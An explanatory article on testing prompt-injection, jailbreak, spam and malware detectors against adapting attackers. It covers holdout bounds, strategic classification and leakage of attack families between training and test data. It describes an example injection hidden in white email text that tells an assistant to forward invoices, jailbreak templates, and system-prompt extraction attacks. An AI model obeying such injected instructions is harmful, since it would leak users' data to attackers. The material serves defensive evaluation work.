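# Held-out test splits for defences whose attackers adapt

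## What a held-out score estimates, and what an adapting attacker changes

A held-out split is a part of a data set that the builders of a machine-learning system keep out of training and tuning and use only to measure the system's performance. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test parts the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Builders of security software also test spam filters, malware classifiers and the newer detectors that screen text sent to a language model on held-out data, and they present the score as a forecast of how the product will perform in use.

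The forecast assumes that using the model does not change the data it will see, which is a safe assumption in many fields. A model that recognises birds in photographs does not change what birds look like, but spammers notice which messages a filter blocks and write different ones.

### One detector, and the words for testing it

An email assistant built on a language model might read and summarise a company employee's incoming mail, and reply to or forward messages on its own. An outsider could send the employee a message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction placed in data that a language model processes and meant to divert the model from its user's task. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets a language model to produce content it is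 meant to refuse.

The company decides to put a *detector* in front of the assistant. A detector is a classifier that labels an input (or, in some products, a model's output) as malicious or benign. A *defence* is any component meant to stop attacks, such as a detector, a filter, a safety-trained model or a combination of these.

To build its detector, the company gathers 10,000 labelled emails. It fits the detector on 8,000 of them, the training data. It uses another 1,000, the validation data, to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as which version to keep and how suspicious an email must look before it is quarantined. The last 1,000 are the test data, which the company should look at only once, after the detector is final. If information about the test data reaches training or tuning, which is called *leakage*, the score comes out too high. This happens when an engineer keeps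 whichever version does best on the test data or, less visibly, when a near-copy of a test email is among the training emails.

The test can produce several metrics. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The *AUC* is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious input above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The *attack success rate* is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed, and the choice between them matters a good deal. An attacker who tries a hundred wordings of the invoice request and gets one through has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by goals.

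The malicious emails in the test data can come from a *static attack set*, a fixed collection made without reference to the defence under test, such as a public list of injections. They can also be *adaptive attacks*, which somebody designed or optimized against that defence. An *attack family* is a group of attacks that share an origin or method, such as a template, generating program or malware lineage.

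The company also has to choose how to split its emails into training and test sets. It can shuffle them all and split them at random. It can train without one attack family, test on that family, and repeat for each family (*leave-one-family-out*), or do the same with whole source datasets (*leave-one-dataset-out*, or LODO). It can also make all the training data older than all the test data (a *temporal holdout*). It would help to first write down a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend.

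### The holdout bound

Suppose the detector is finished. Each test email counts as 0 if the detector labels it correctly and 1 if not, and the average of the thousand zeros and ones is the test error. What the company would like to know is the true error, the average over the whole stream of mail from which the test emails came. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value. For a test set of n items it gives

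Pr( |test error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) takes a few lines: hold the classifier fixed, and its errors on independently drawn items are themselves independent draws, so the inequality applies directly. To get a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of being wrong that one will accept, and solve:

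ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root of that is 0.043. A test error of 6% therefore puts the true error between 1.7% and 10.3%, with 95% confidence. (Hoeffding's bound is cautious. For error rates near zero the usual binomial intervals are narrower, about 1.5 points either side in this case.)

The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the detector is or how the company trained it, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But the margin shrinks slowly as the test set grows. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses the bound to calculate that a project needs 185 test items for a margin of ten points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 for a margin of one point at 99%. For any particular rate, n is the number of items used to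 calculate that rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 test emails are injections, the margin on the share of injections that the detector misses is 13.6 points.

The guarantee holds only if the test items are independent of one another, they come from the same distribution as the mail the detector will process in use, and the company fixed the detector before looking at them. A test set in which 400 emails are rewordings of one template violates independence and is about as informative as a far smaller one. Repeated use of the test data violates the third condition. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that when one picks the model with the lowest test error out of many, that error will underestimate the true error, "sometimes substantially". Careful engineering can fix both problems, but it cannot make future mail come from the same distribution as the test mail, because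 some of the senders want the detector to fail.

### Inputs that depend on the classifier

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin with an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' household correlates with a student's success, so a school could use it to select applicants. Once parents hear of the rule, they can buy books and leave them unread in the attic. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

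Hardt and colleagues model this as a two-player game. "Jury" publishes a classifier f. "Contestant" holds an input x and may swap it for another input y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant gets +1 if f accepts the input and −1 if f rejects it, so it chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). It therefore changes x only if f accepts some y with a cost below 2, the difference between the two outcomes, and then it picks the lowest-cost accepted y. Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which f gives the altered input the correct label for the original.

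In the email example, acceptance means delivery to the assistant, x is the injection as the attacker first wrote it, and y is a rewording. The cost is whatever the attacker loses by rewording. In Hardt and colleagues' spam example, a message is worth much less to the spammer without its link to malware, but changing its length loses the spammer nothing. A detector that relies on features the attacker can change without loss, such as length, can do very well on old mail but badly on new mail.

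"Strategic Classification" proves that, for a broad class of costs it calls separable, Jury (the player who chooses the classifier) has an efficient method that comes close to the best achievable accuracy. Costs are separable when the cost of moving from x to y is just the extra cost of being at y. The method raises the threshold for a favourable classification by the most a contestant would spend to reach it. The paper compares the method with a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 7,076 short user tips from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. With simulated gaming, the method was more accurate, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. The paper describes its cost coefficients as "rather arbitrary".

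Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs that behave like ordinary distances, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which in practice means infeasible for large problems. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a class of classifiers that becomes unlearnable once people respond to the classifier, even though everyone has the same costs and knows the classifier, so gathering more data does not always solve the problem.

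*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) generalises strategic classification and does not require a cost function. It replaces the fixed distribution D of ordinary learning theory with D(f), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model f. The loss of f on D(f) is its *performative risk*. The paper also defines a *decoupled* risk, the loss of one model on the data that results from deploying another.

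In security, a held-out score estimates the decoupled risk. The company's test emails date from when an older filter g, or no filter, protected the assistant, and the attackers wrote them to get past g. Testing f on those emails estimates its error on D(g). Once f is in use, its inputs come from D(f), and no email collected beforehand was drawn from that distribution.

A defender can release the detector, collect the new attacks, and retrain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model cause only small enough changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Attackers who all move to a new template after a minor update to the detector would break the last condition.

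Their framework also treats D(·) as fixed, so the same model deployed at two different times must produce the same data. That seems doubtful for attackers, since the first person to evade a detector can publish a tool that makes evasion easier for everyone else. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the current classifier change the future costs of adapting. Its example, again from admissions, is that when American colleges made entrance tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching.

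### Three parts of the gap

With this notation the distance between a test score and later performance comes apart into pieces. Write R(f, D) for the error of f on inputs from D, D₀(g) for the mail at the time of collection, when g was in place, and Dₜ for the mail at a later time t. The error that the company eventually suffers is R(f, Dₜ(f)). Subtract the test error from it, and the difference equals the sum of three terms:

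| Part of the gap | Difference | What helps to measure or shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | R(f, D₀(g)) − test error | More test items, independent of one another |
| Change that would have happened without f | R(f, Dₜ(g)) − R(f, D₀(g)) | A temporal holdout; held-out families or datasets as a rougher substitute |
| Attackers' response to f | R(f, Dₜ(f)) − R(f, Dₜ(g)) | Adaptive attacks made against f itself |

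The intermediate quantities cancel, so this is an identity that holds whenever the distributions exist. In an invented example, the detector misses 6% of the injections in the test data, and its true miss rate on mail from that period is 7%. Six months later, attackers have adopted new tricks for reasons unrelated to this company, and the detector would miss 11% of injections even if nobody had responded to it. Because some attackers did respond, it misses 40%. The three terms are therefore 1, 4 and 29 points.

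Hoeffding's bound applies only to the 1-point gap. A larger test set drawn from the same old mail would bring the company's estimate closer to 7%, with more confidence, but no closer to 40%.

Dated collections of real data give some idea of the drift term. The response term is harder to estimate because it compares what happens when senders react to the detector with what would happen if they didn't, and only one of these occurs. The company can approximate the case without a reaction by running f silently for a while, logging what it would have quarantined but blocking nothing, so that senders have nothing to react to. To see the case with a reaction, it must either release the detector and wait, or have somebody attack it first, the way researchers now attack published defences.

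Attackers' responses don't always hurt the defender. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, a contestant changes nothing if the easiest route to acceptance takes more effort than acceptance is worth. Some attackers will give up, which makes the miss rate misleading. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 injections, and the 90 attackers who failed go elsewhere. The remaining ten all get through again. The miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%, but the company still suffers ten successful attacks.

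### Testing against a modelled attacker

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, argued that standard evaluation methods cannot measure how a classifier will perform once attackers adapt to it. They mainly criticised cross-validation, which cuts the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and rotates. The same objection applies to bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. Both methods resample a single collection, so every test set follows that collection's distribution. They assume *stationarity*, meaning that data in operation will look like data at design time. An adversary who studies the classifier makes the problem "highly non-stationary", and nobody can predict from old data how many attacks will come or of what kind. In the terms above, cross-validation makes better use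 of the data for estimating R(f, D₀(g)), but it does not account for the attacker's response to f.

They distinguish this from ordinary drift as well. A test for drift asks whether a classifier recovers quickly after the data have changed. A security evaluation should find the serious attacks before deployment, and since one cannot predict them, Biggio and colleagues propose to ask "what if" and simulate. The designer starts by describing an adversary under three headings:

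- The goal. The attacker may want malicious inputs to pass, to block legitimate users, or to extract private information, and may care about particular inputs or about any that work.
- The knowledge. The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the fitted parameters, or only the labels that come back when probing the classifier.
- The capability. The attacker may control training data, test data or both, in some share, and may change some features by some amount without destroying what makes the input useful.

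For the email assistant, this might read, "The attacker wants to make the assistant forward invoices with any one message. The attacker does not know the detector's parameters, but can open an account and see which test messages the assistant answers. The attacker controls the whole text of the message, as long as the instruction still works on the assistant." Assuming that attackers lack the parameters is a consequential choice. Hardt and colleagues caution that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks out and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its outcomes.

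From the description follows an attack strategy, and from the strategy a distribution of test data. Biggio and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable A to each sample, which records whether the adversary has manipulated it. For each class Y (legitimate or malicious) the inputs X then follow a mixture:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A = yes) · p(A = yes|Y) + p(X|Y, A = no) · p(A = no|Y)

The untouched samples keep their old distribution, so the designer can draw them from the held-out data. The manipulated samples come from a program that simulates the attack. To build a test set, the designer repeatedly picks a class, picks whether the sample is manipulated, and draws a sample of that kind. If the manipulated share is zero, this is the classical test.

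Their spam example shows the benefit of the extra work. They took the first 20,000 messages, in chronological order, from the public TREC 2007 email corpus, then trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. They compared eight linear filters, one for each combination of two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter and can insert or disguise up to a set number of words per message, always choosing those that lower the spam score most. They measured performance by the part of the AUC at false positive rates of at most 10%, because losing legitimate mail is worse than letting spam through.

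With no words changed, the eight filters performed almost identically, so a designer going by the classical test could have picked any of them. As the attacker changed more words, their scores fell at very different rates. Every filter's score reached zero, meaning all spam passed, somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held up better than the other seven filters throughout.

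Two further examples show the same pattern. A system that checks both face and fingerprint, set to admit 0.1% of impostors, would admit 10% of those with a perfect copy of the right face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the right fingerprint. Of two settings for a network intrusion detector, the one that looked slightly better in the clean test became the worse one when an attacker's samples made up about 1% of the training data.

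All these figures depend on how the attacker is modelled. It is a severe assumption that the spammer knows all the weights, and the simulation edits lists of word occurrences instead of writing actual emails. Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect fake faces and fingerprints may be too pessimistic. The same figures would be too optimistic if an attacker used an idea that nobody had modelled. The method gives a curve of error against attacker strength, not a forecast of the error in use, so the designer has to judge how far along the curve real attackers will get. The curve is still much more informative than cross-validation, which gives only the point at zero strength.

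Training can also require a simulated attacker. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) notes that one established way of training for strategic settings requires a routine that computes how people would respond to any classifier. Such routines exist in closed form for linear classifiers, but finding the best response to a neural network that reads email is a hard search problem.

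### How large the response can be in simulation

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, measured the error of linear classifiers before and after their subjects adapt. They sorted the features of several public data sets into those a person cannot change, those a person can change only by really improving (income, for a borrower), and those a person can manipulate without changing their true label. They measured ordinary test error by five-fold cross-validation, then measured it again after letting every subject change the manipulable features with the least effort needed to win a favourable label. They call this second figure worst-case deployment error. The classifiers included a standard logistic regression and the same method without the manipulable features.

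| Data set | Standard classifier, test error | Standard classifier, after adaptation | Without manipulable features, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 29.52% | 34.69% | 29.66% |
| Census income | 23.05% | 49.15% | 33.55% |
| German credit risk | 30.85% | 39.30% | 36.10% |
| Email spam | 7.11% | 38.88% | 10.18% |

The spam data are closest to the email assistant's case. A single test set the size of the full data set, 4,601 messages, would have a sampling margin of about two points. The simulated response adds almost 32 points to the error. That figure has a standard deviation of 11 points across the five folds, but even if the error were 11 points lower, it would still be nearly four times the test error.

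Going by the test errors in the table, the company would choose the standard classifier on all four data sets, but after adaptation that would be the worse choice on every one. If only a random share of people adapted, the standard spam filter would lose its advantage once that share reached about one in ten. For census income the share would have to be about two in five, because the manipulable features there are very informative when people don't manipulate them.

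The unchanged error in the last column follows from the setup, because a classifier that ignores the manipulable features cannot respond to changes in them. This holds as long as the features are sorted correctly. Chen and colleagues assumed the sorting and the costs, and they gave every subject full knowledge of the classifier. The experiment does show that ordinary classifiers on ordinary data can have a low test error and a very high error after adaptation.

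### Causal and spurious features

A theorem in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why leaving features out can help. In the paper, a feature is causal if it influences the outcome, and spurious if it accompanies the outcome only because a hidden factor U drives both. In the running example of bank loans, income is causal for repayment, while education may only correlate with repayment because socioeconomic background affects both.

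In their example, a bank trains a classifier on data from before anyone adapted. Rejected applicants then change their features, up to some limit. The loss is cross-entropy, which grows without bound as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If the classifier uses only causal features, its loss after adaptation is at most H(U) + H(Y|X), where H(U) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the hidden factor U, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome Y given the features X. If the classifier also uses spurious features, its loss has no such bound.

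The proof splits the loss after adaptation into three non-negative terms. The first is the extra loss from not observing U. The second, the transfer error, is the extra loss from using the classifier that was best for the old data instead of the one that is best for the new data. The third is randomness in the outcome. The relation between causal features and the outcome is the same before and after people adapt, so the best causal classifier for the old data is also the best for the new data, and its transfer error is zero. When people alter spurious features, they break the old correlation with the outcome, and the transfer error can then become arbitrarily large. Causal classifiers have a larger first term, however, because they discard the information that spurious features carry about U.

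The theorem makes strong assumptions. The causal diagram must be right, people must be unable to change U, and the causal features and U must keep producing the outcome in the same way. The trained classifier must also be exactly optimal for the old distribution, so the theorem ignores the sampling error of real training sets. "No limit" applies to cross-entropy, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. It also describes what can happen, so a given classifier with spurious features may still do well against people who can change their features only slightly.

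Góis and colleagues prove a second result that looks stronger. Suppose the features and U fully determine the outcome, U can change the outcome only within a limited region, and people have a large enough budget to leave that region. Then some causal classifier makes no errors after adaptation, and a larger budget does no harm. The proof also assumes that the underlying score is continuous and moves in one direction with each causal feature, and that an ordinary distance measures how much of the budget a change uses. The result holds because an applicant who raises their income really does become a good borrower, which the applicant has no reason to avoid. The analogy with attackers fails here, because someone who sends a prompt injection gains nothing if the message gets past the detector by becoming harmless. The first theorem needs only a stable link between causal features and outcome,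 and it is more useful to a defender.

In their simulations, with one causal and one spurious feature, the best classifier after adaptation put less weight on the spurious feature as the budget grew, and eventually none. They also tuned classifiers for one budget and tested them at another. When people had a larger budget than expected, classifiers that used the spurious feature did badly, while the causal ones stayed accurate. Anyone who tests a detector against a simulated attacker has to guess the attacker's budget, and a wrong guess does more harm when the detector relies on spurious features.

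For email, candidate causal and spurious features are easy to name. A message is an injection because it contains an instruction that the assistant would obey, while white text or a free webmail address only tends to accompany one. But a neural network that reads raw text has no explicit list of features from which to remove the spurious ones. Chen and colleagues point out that even with such a list, sorting the features is itself a causal inference problem.

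## How attack families leak between training and test data

A test can show whether a detector relies on spurious features, such as the wording of a jailbreak template, if those features differ between the training and test data. If the same template appears in both, a detector that has learned only the template can score as well as one that recognises attacks.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, found some form of leakage in 57% of the papers it covered. It measured the effect by fine-tuning models to detect vulnerable code, adding 20%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the test set to their training data. The models' F1 scores rose almost linearly with the share leaked. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall, the share of positive items that the model flags.) The leaked items in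 that experiment were exact copies, but attack data also leak through variants from the same family, which are harder to find.

### Why a random split separates relatives

A random split by row treats each row as an independent sample. Rows of attack data are rarely independent, because once somebody writes an attack that works, people or programs produce variations on it.

Suppose a family has m members, and the split randomly sends a share q of all rows to the test set. A test item has no relative in the training data only if the other m − 1 members also went to the test set, and the probability of that is about q^(m−1). With q at 20%, a test item from a near-duplicate pair has its twin in the training data 80% of the time. In a family of four, 99.2% of test items have a relative there. In a family of ten, only about one test item in two million has none.

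Attack families are easy to produce with a language model. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, had too few examples of two kinds of attack, so it used GPT-4o-mini to write three paraphrases of each real one. These paraphrases make up 801 of the 2,070 injections in its test set, and *PIDS-Bench* warns that the two kinds are more uniform in wording than attacks from outside sources. Anyone who splits such data by row, without keeping paraphrases of the same attack together, will test almost entirely on variants of training items.

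### Ten templates and a hundred requests

Jailbreak data often form a grid that combines each template with the same set of harmful requests. A template might be a role-play scene with a blank for the request. Ten templates and 100 requests make 1,000 prompts. A developer who wants to test on a fifth of them can split the grid in four ways.

The last three columns give the share of test attacks that three hypothetical detectors would catch simply by matching prompts against the training data. The first flags any prompt that uses a training template, the second flags any prompt that contains a training request, and the third flags prompts of either kind.

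| Split | Training prompts | Test prompts | New in the test | Knows templates | Knows requests | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random by row | 800 | 200 | Only the combination | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grouped by template | 800 | 200 (2 templates × 100 requests) | Templates | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Grouped by request | 800 | 200 (10 templates × 20 requests) | Requests | 100% | 0% | 100% |
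| Doubly grouped | 640 | 40 (2 templates × 20 requests) | Templates and requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the random split, a test prompt shares its template with about 79 training prompts and its request with about 7, on average. Grouping by template removes the template overlap but leaves the request overlap, and grouping by request does the reverse. Only the split grouped by both reveals the third detector's weakness.

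This split leaves a small test set and puts 320 prompts in neither part. Of these, 160 combine a held-out template with a training request, and 160 combine a training template with a held-out request. The developer can't train on any of them without exposing the defence to a held-out template or request, but can use them as two extra test sets. The 40 remaining test prompts have a Hoeffding margin of about 21 points, compared with 10 for a test set of 200, and that margin assumes the prompts are independent, which is not the case when they share two templates. Rotation helps somewhat, although the results still depend on only ten templates. The developer can divide the templates into five pairs and the requests into five sets of twenty, then train once for each of the 25 combinations, so that every prompt is tested exactly once by a defence trained on neither its template nor its request.

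Which split to use depends on what the developer expects attackers to do. The request-grouped score is relevant if attackers will mostly paste new requests into templates they find online, but it greatly overstates the defence's performance if they will write new templates.

Some data sets cannot be split by underlying request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that all the prompts in one released attack set share a single request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so there is no second request to hold out.

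Data from software agents have templates too, which describe the tasks users give the agent. *DriftNet* (2026) trains and tests a detector for hijacked agents on a corpus of 12,536 agent runs that comes with two splits. One is stratified, and the other has no task template in common between its training, validation and test parts. DriftNet uses the second for all its experiments, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the task. Since benign runs also have a user task, this split groups them by template along with the attacked ones.

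### A doubly grouped test with real detectors

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used a split of this kind and reported results for every combination. They studied attacks that get an assistant to reveal confidential text, such as its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Each malicious sample pairs one of 212 system prompts with an attack from one of 83 templates. Each benign sample pairs a system prompt with an ordinary question. Zhang and colleagues set aside 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the templates, then trained on 80% of the samples built from the rest and tested on the other 20%. Three further tests used new system prompts with known attacks, known system prompts with new attacks, and new system prompts with new attacks.

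Their detector appends a sentence to the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and records the probability that the language model assigns to each token (word or piece of a word) of that sentence. A small network turns these probabilities into a risk score. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input itself, with nothing appended. These are the AUCs for four of the eleven language models:

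| Language model and detector | Both known | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, last 20 tokens | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, appended sentence | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last 20 tokens | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, appended sentence | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Llama-4-Scout, last 20 tokens | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.557 | 0.545 |
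| Llama-4-Scout, appended sentence | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Kimi-K3, last 20 tokens | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Kimi-K3, appended sentence | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.991 |

New system prompts barely affect the simpler detector, but new attack templates bring it close to chance on Llama-4-Scout. This is probably because malicious inputs tend to end with the attacker's text, so the network could learn how the known templates end. A test split that held out 30% of the system prompts but no attack templates would have shown almost no drop in performance, wrongly suggesting that the detector generalises.

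The ordinary test also gets the ranking wrong. The simpler detector had the higher AUC on four of the eleven models when both parts were known, but it did worse on all eleven when the attacks were new.

The appended-sentence detector scored at least 0.944 in every cell, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on particular templates. But the 3,700 malicious samples in the new-attacks test come from only about 25 templates, drawn from the same two collections as the training templates, so some may closely resemble those used in training. In a stricter check on Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on the other, and the AUC was 0.996. However, all the benign questions in the system-prompt tests come from a single data set, so the detector could have used any cue in their style in all four cells.

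### Copied data sets and malware lineages

The same attack family can also appear in several data sets. Researchers who publish a jailbreak collection often start from somebody else's list of harmful requests, add their own, and give the result a new name. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on copies of the training requests.

Malware families also leak between training and test data. When a malware author recompiles a program, packs it differently or changes the address of the server it reports to, the new build gets a new cryptographic hash, even though most of the code is the same. A check for identical files misses these builds, which is why data sets such as EMBER2024 need rules for near-duplicates. A random split then puts some builds of one lineage in the training data and others in the test data. Preventing this requires keeping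 each lineage entirely in one part, which depends on reliable lineage labels or a measure of similarity between files.

The same thing happens with ordinary source code. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of research on finding vulnerable code, reports that many widely used data sets have no fixed split, or have a random one that ignores the order in which samples from the same project arose. Duplicates across the training and test data let models memorise samples, which inflates the results. The survey recommends removing duplicates and testing models on code that is newer than their training data.

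### Auditing sources for overlap

Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, checked for copying before admitting a data set to an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors. The procedure is simple enough to reuse:

1. Take one source and pool all the others of the same class, attack or benign.
2. Put everything in lower case and split it at the spaces. Count the share of the source's prompts that have at least one sequence of 13 consecutive words in common with the pool.
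3. Turn every prompt into a vector with MPNet, a model that places sentences of similar meaning close together. For each prompt in the source, find the nearest neighbour in the pool by cosine similarity, where 1 is the maximum.
4. Count the share of prompts whose nearest neighbour scores at least 0.85, which Narendra treats as a strong paraphrase. (A second count at 0.70 picks up looser similarity of topic.)
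5. Admit the source only if the shares from step 2 and from the 0.85 count are both at most 5%.

Fourteen sources passed, with at most 0.07% of prompts sharing a 13-word sequence and at most 0.87% having a strong paraphrase. The rejections are more interesting. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, had few shared sequences, but about 15% of its prompts had a strong paraphrase elsewhere. For HarmBench, another standard collection, the figure was about 10%. An audit by word sequences alone would have let AdvBench in. (Narendra also lists WildJailbreak among the exclusions, at about 3.5%, although that is under the stated limit.)

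Each measure catches some overlap that the other misses. Step 2 looks for shared 13-word sequences, so it misses even identical copies of requests with twelve words or fewer, which step 3 should catch. But step 3 compares vectors that represent whole texts, so it may miss a reworded injection inside two long, unrelated documents. The four sources of indirect injections had zero overlap on every measure, including shared seven-word sequences. This rules out verbatim copying long enough to matter, but not this kind of paraphrase.

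Narendra's own detector is a linear classifier that takes as input the internal states of a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. On sources absent from the classifier's training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed) was 0.77 to 0.84 for direct attacks and 0.91 to 0.92 for indirect ones. The audit covers only the classifier's training data, not the data other people had used to train the guard models. One of those models, WildGuard, was trained on what Narendra calls "a closely related data mix".

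### Comparing grouped and ungrouped scores

Another approach keeps the duplicates and measures how much they raise the score. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes such a method. The paper is a vendor's study of its own detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks.

Their program cuts each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of distinct pieces they share, divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. Computing it for every pair would take some 73 million comparisons, so the program uses MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing. MinHash hashes all the pieces of a prompt, keeps the smallest value, and repeats this with many hash functions. These smallest values form the prompt's signature. The probability that two prompts have the same smallest value for a given function equals their Jaccard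 similarity, so the share of matching values estimates it. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts prompts into buckets by parts of their signatures, and only prompts that share a bucket become candidates for a link.

Goehausen and Sousa group prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, along with prompts connected through a chain of such links. They then run five-fold cross-validation twice with the same model and settings, once splitting by row and once keeping every group within a single fold. The first F1 score minus the second estimates how much the score rises when near-duplicates appear in both training and test data.

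This is a good design, but Goehausen and Sousa give no figure for the difference. Their headline F1 of 97.4%, at a false positive rate of 1%, comes from the run that split by row. As a control, they also shuffle the correct labels, score the detector's existing predictions against them, and get results at chance level. This can't be evidence against leakage, as they take it to be, because a detector that had memorised every test item would also score at chance against shuffled labels.

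Suppose two prompts come from one template and have *a* pieces in common, while each has *b* pieces of its own from its request. Their similarity is a / (a + 2b), which reaches the 0.8 threshold only when *a* is at least eight times *b*. With requests of 100 characters, prompts from a 1,000-character template are therefore grouped together, but prompts from a 200-character template are not. Two prompts that put the same request in different wrappers are grouped only if the request is at least eight times as long as the wrapper, which hardly ever happens. This clustering therefore approximates grouping by template when the templates are long, and it almost never groups by request.

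### Tracing where the test prompts came from

A paper's description of its data can be enough to raise the question of whether attack families leaked between training and test. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier on the internal states of language models to recognise jailbreaks, then used it to decide which layers to skip while the model answers. They trained on a public dataset, Jailbreak Classification, and ran the final test on 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from another, In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. Skipping layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left 94 of the benign answers intact.

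The training set, Jailbreak Classification, drew its jailbreaks from the In the Wild collection, which also supplied the 100 test prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis say this and give it as a reason for their choice, and they describe the test as "distinct from the training corpus". Their paper mentions no step that removes prompts common to both. The test prompts may not have been in the training data, since a sample of 100 from a large collection could miss the part used for training, or they might have filtered out duplicates without saying so. But the 78% can't count as a result on new attacks, because even without exact copies, the test would still draw on the same pool of templates that people share online.

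One could address this with little effort by matching the 100 jailbreaks against the training set, first exactly and then by nearest neighbour, and reporting the success rate separately for prompts with and without an exact or close match. If the two rates were similar, the shared origin would matter much less.

Larger collections record some of this history in their labels. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) present JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. Each row has a source label. Jailbreak rows also have a "tactic" label, which is 1 for requests rewritten or wrapped to evade safeguards and 0 for bare requests. Developers can use these labels to hold out whole sources, or to train on bare requests and test on disguised ones.

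The source label in JailbreakDB can name a data set, an aggregate of several data sets, or an attack method. Holding out a data set by name therefore doesn't help if an aggregate in the training data contains the same prompts. JailbreakDB also doesn't identify the template or underlying request, so it doesn't provide the doubly grouped split ready-made. One could recover part of that split by searching for the text of each bare request inside the disguised prompts. This would find requests pasted unchanged into a template, but miss those that were encoded, translated or rephrased.

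### What deduplication cannot catch

These searches all look for similar text, but attacks from the same family can share very little of it. For example, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.4% of the malicious instructions in a test set. A check of four-word sequences found no near-duplicates between training and test data, and the highest Jaccard similarity for any test item was 0.39. Yet both sets use the same attack templates by design, with different text around them, so the 99.4% measures detection of known attacks in new documents. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their clustering also misses heavy paraphrase, changes of language and encoded text. They add that public injection data sets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern language model, and developers cannot detect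 this by comparing their own training and test files.

Two samples can also be related because the same program made them, even if they don't resemble each other. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing attacks on AI agents. AgentDojo inserts injections at predictable points in a conversation, and they usually make the text longer. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers and none of the text itself: four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of texts. On new tasks in the applications it had trained on, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the usual detectors, which read the model's internal states.

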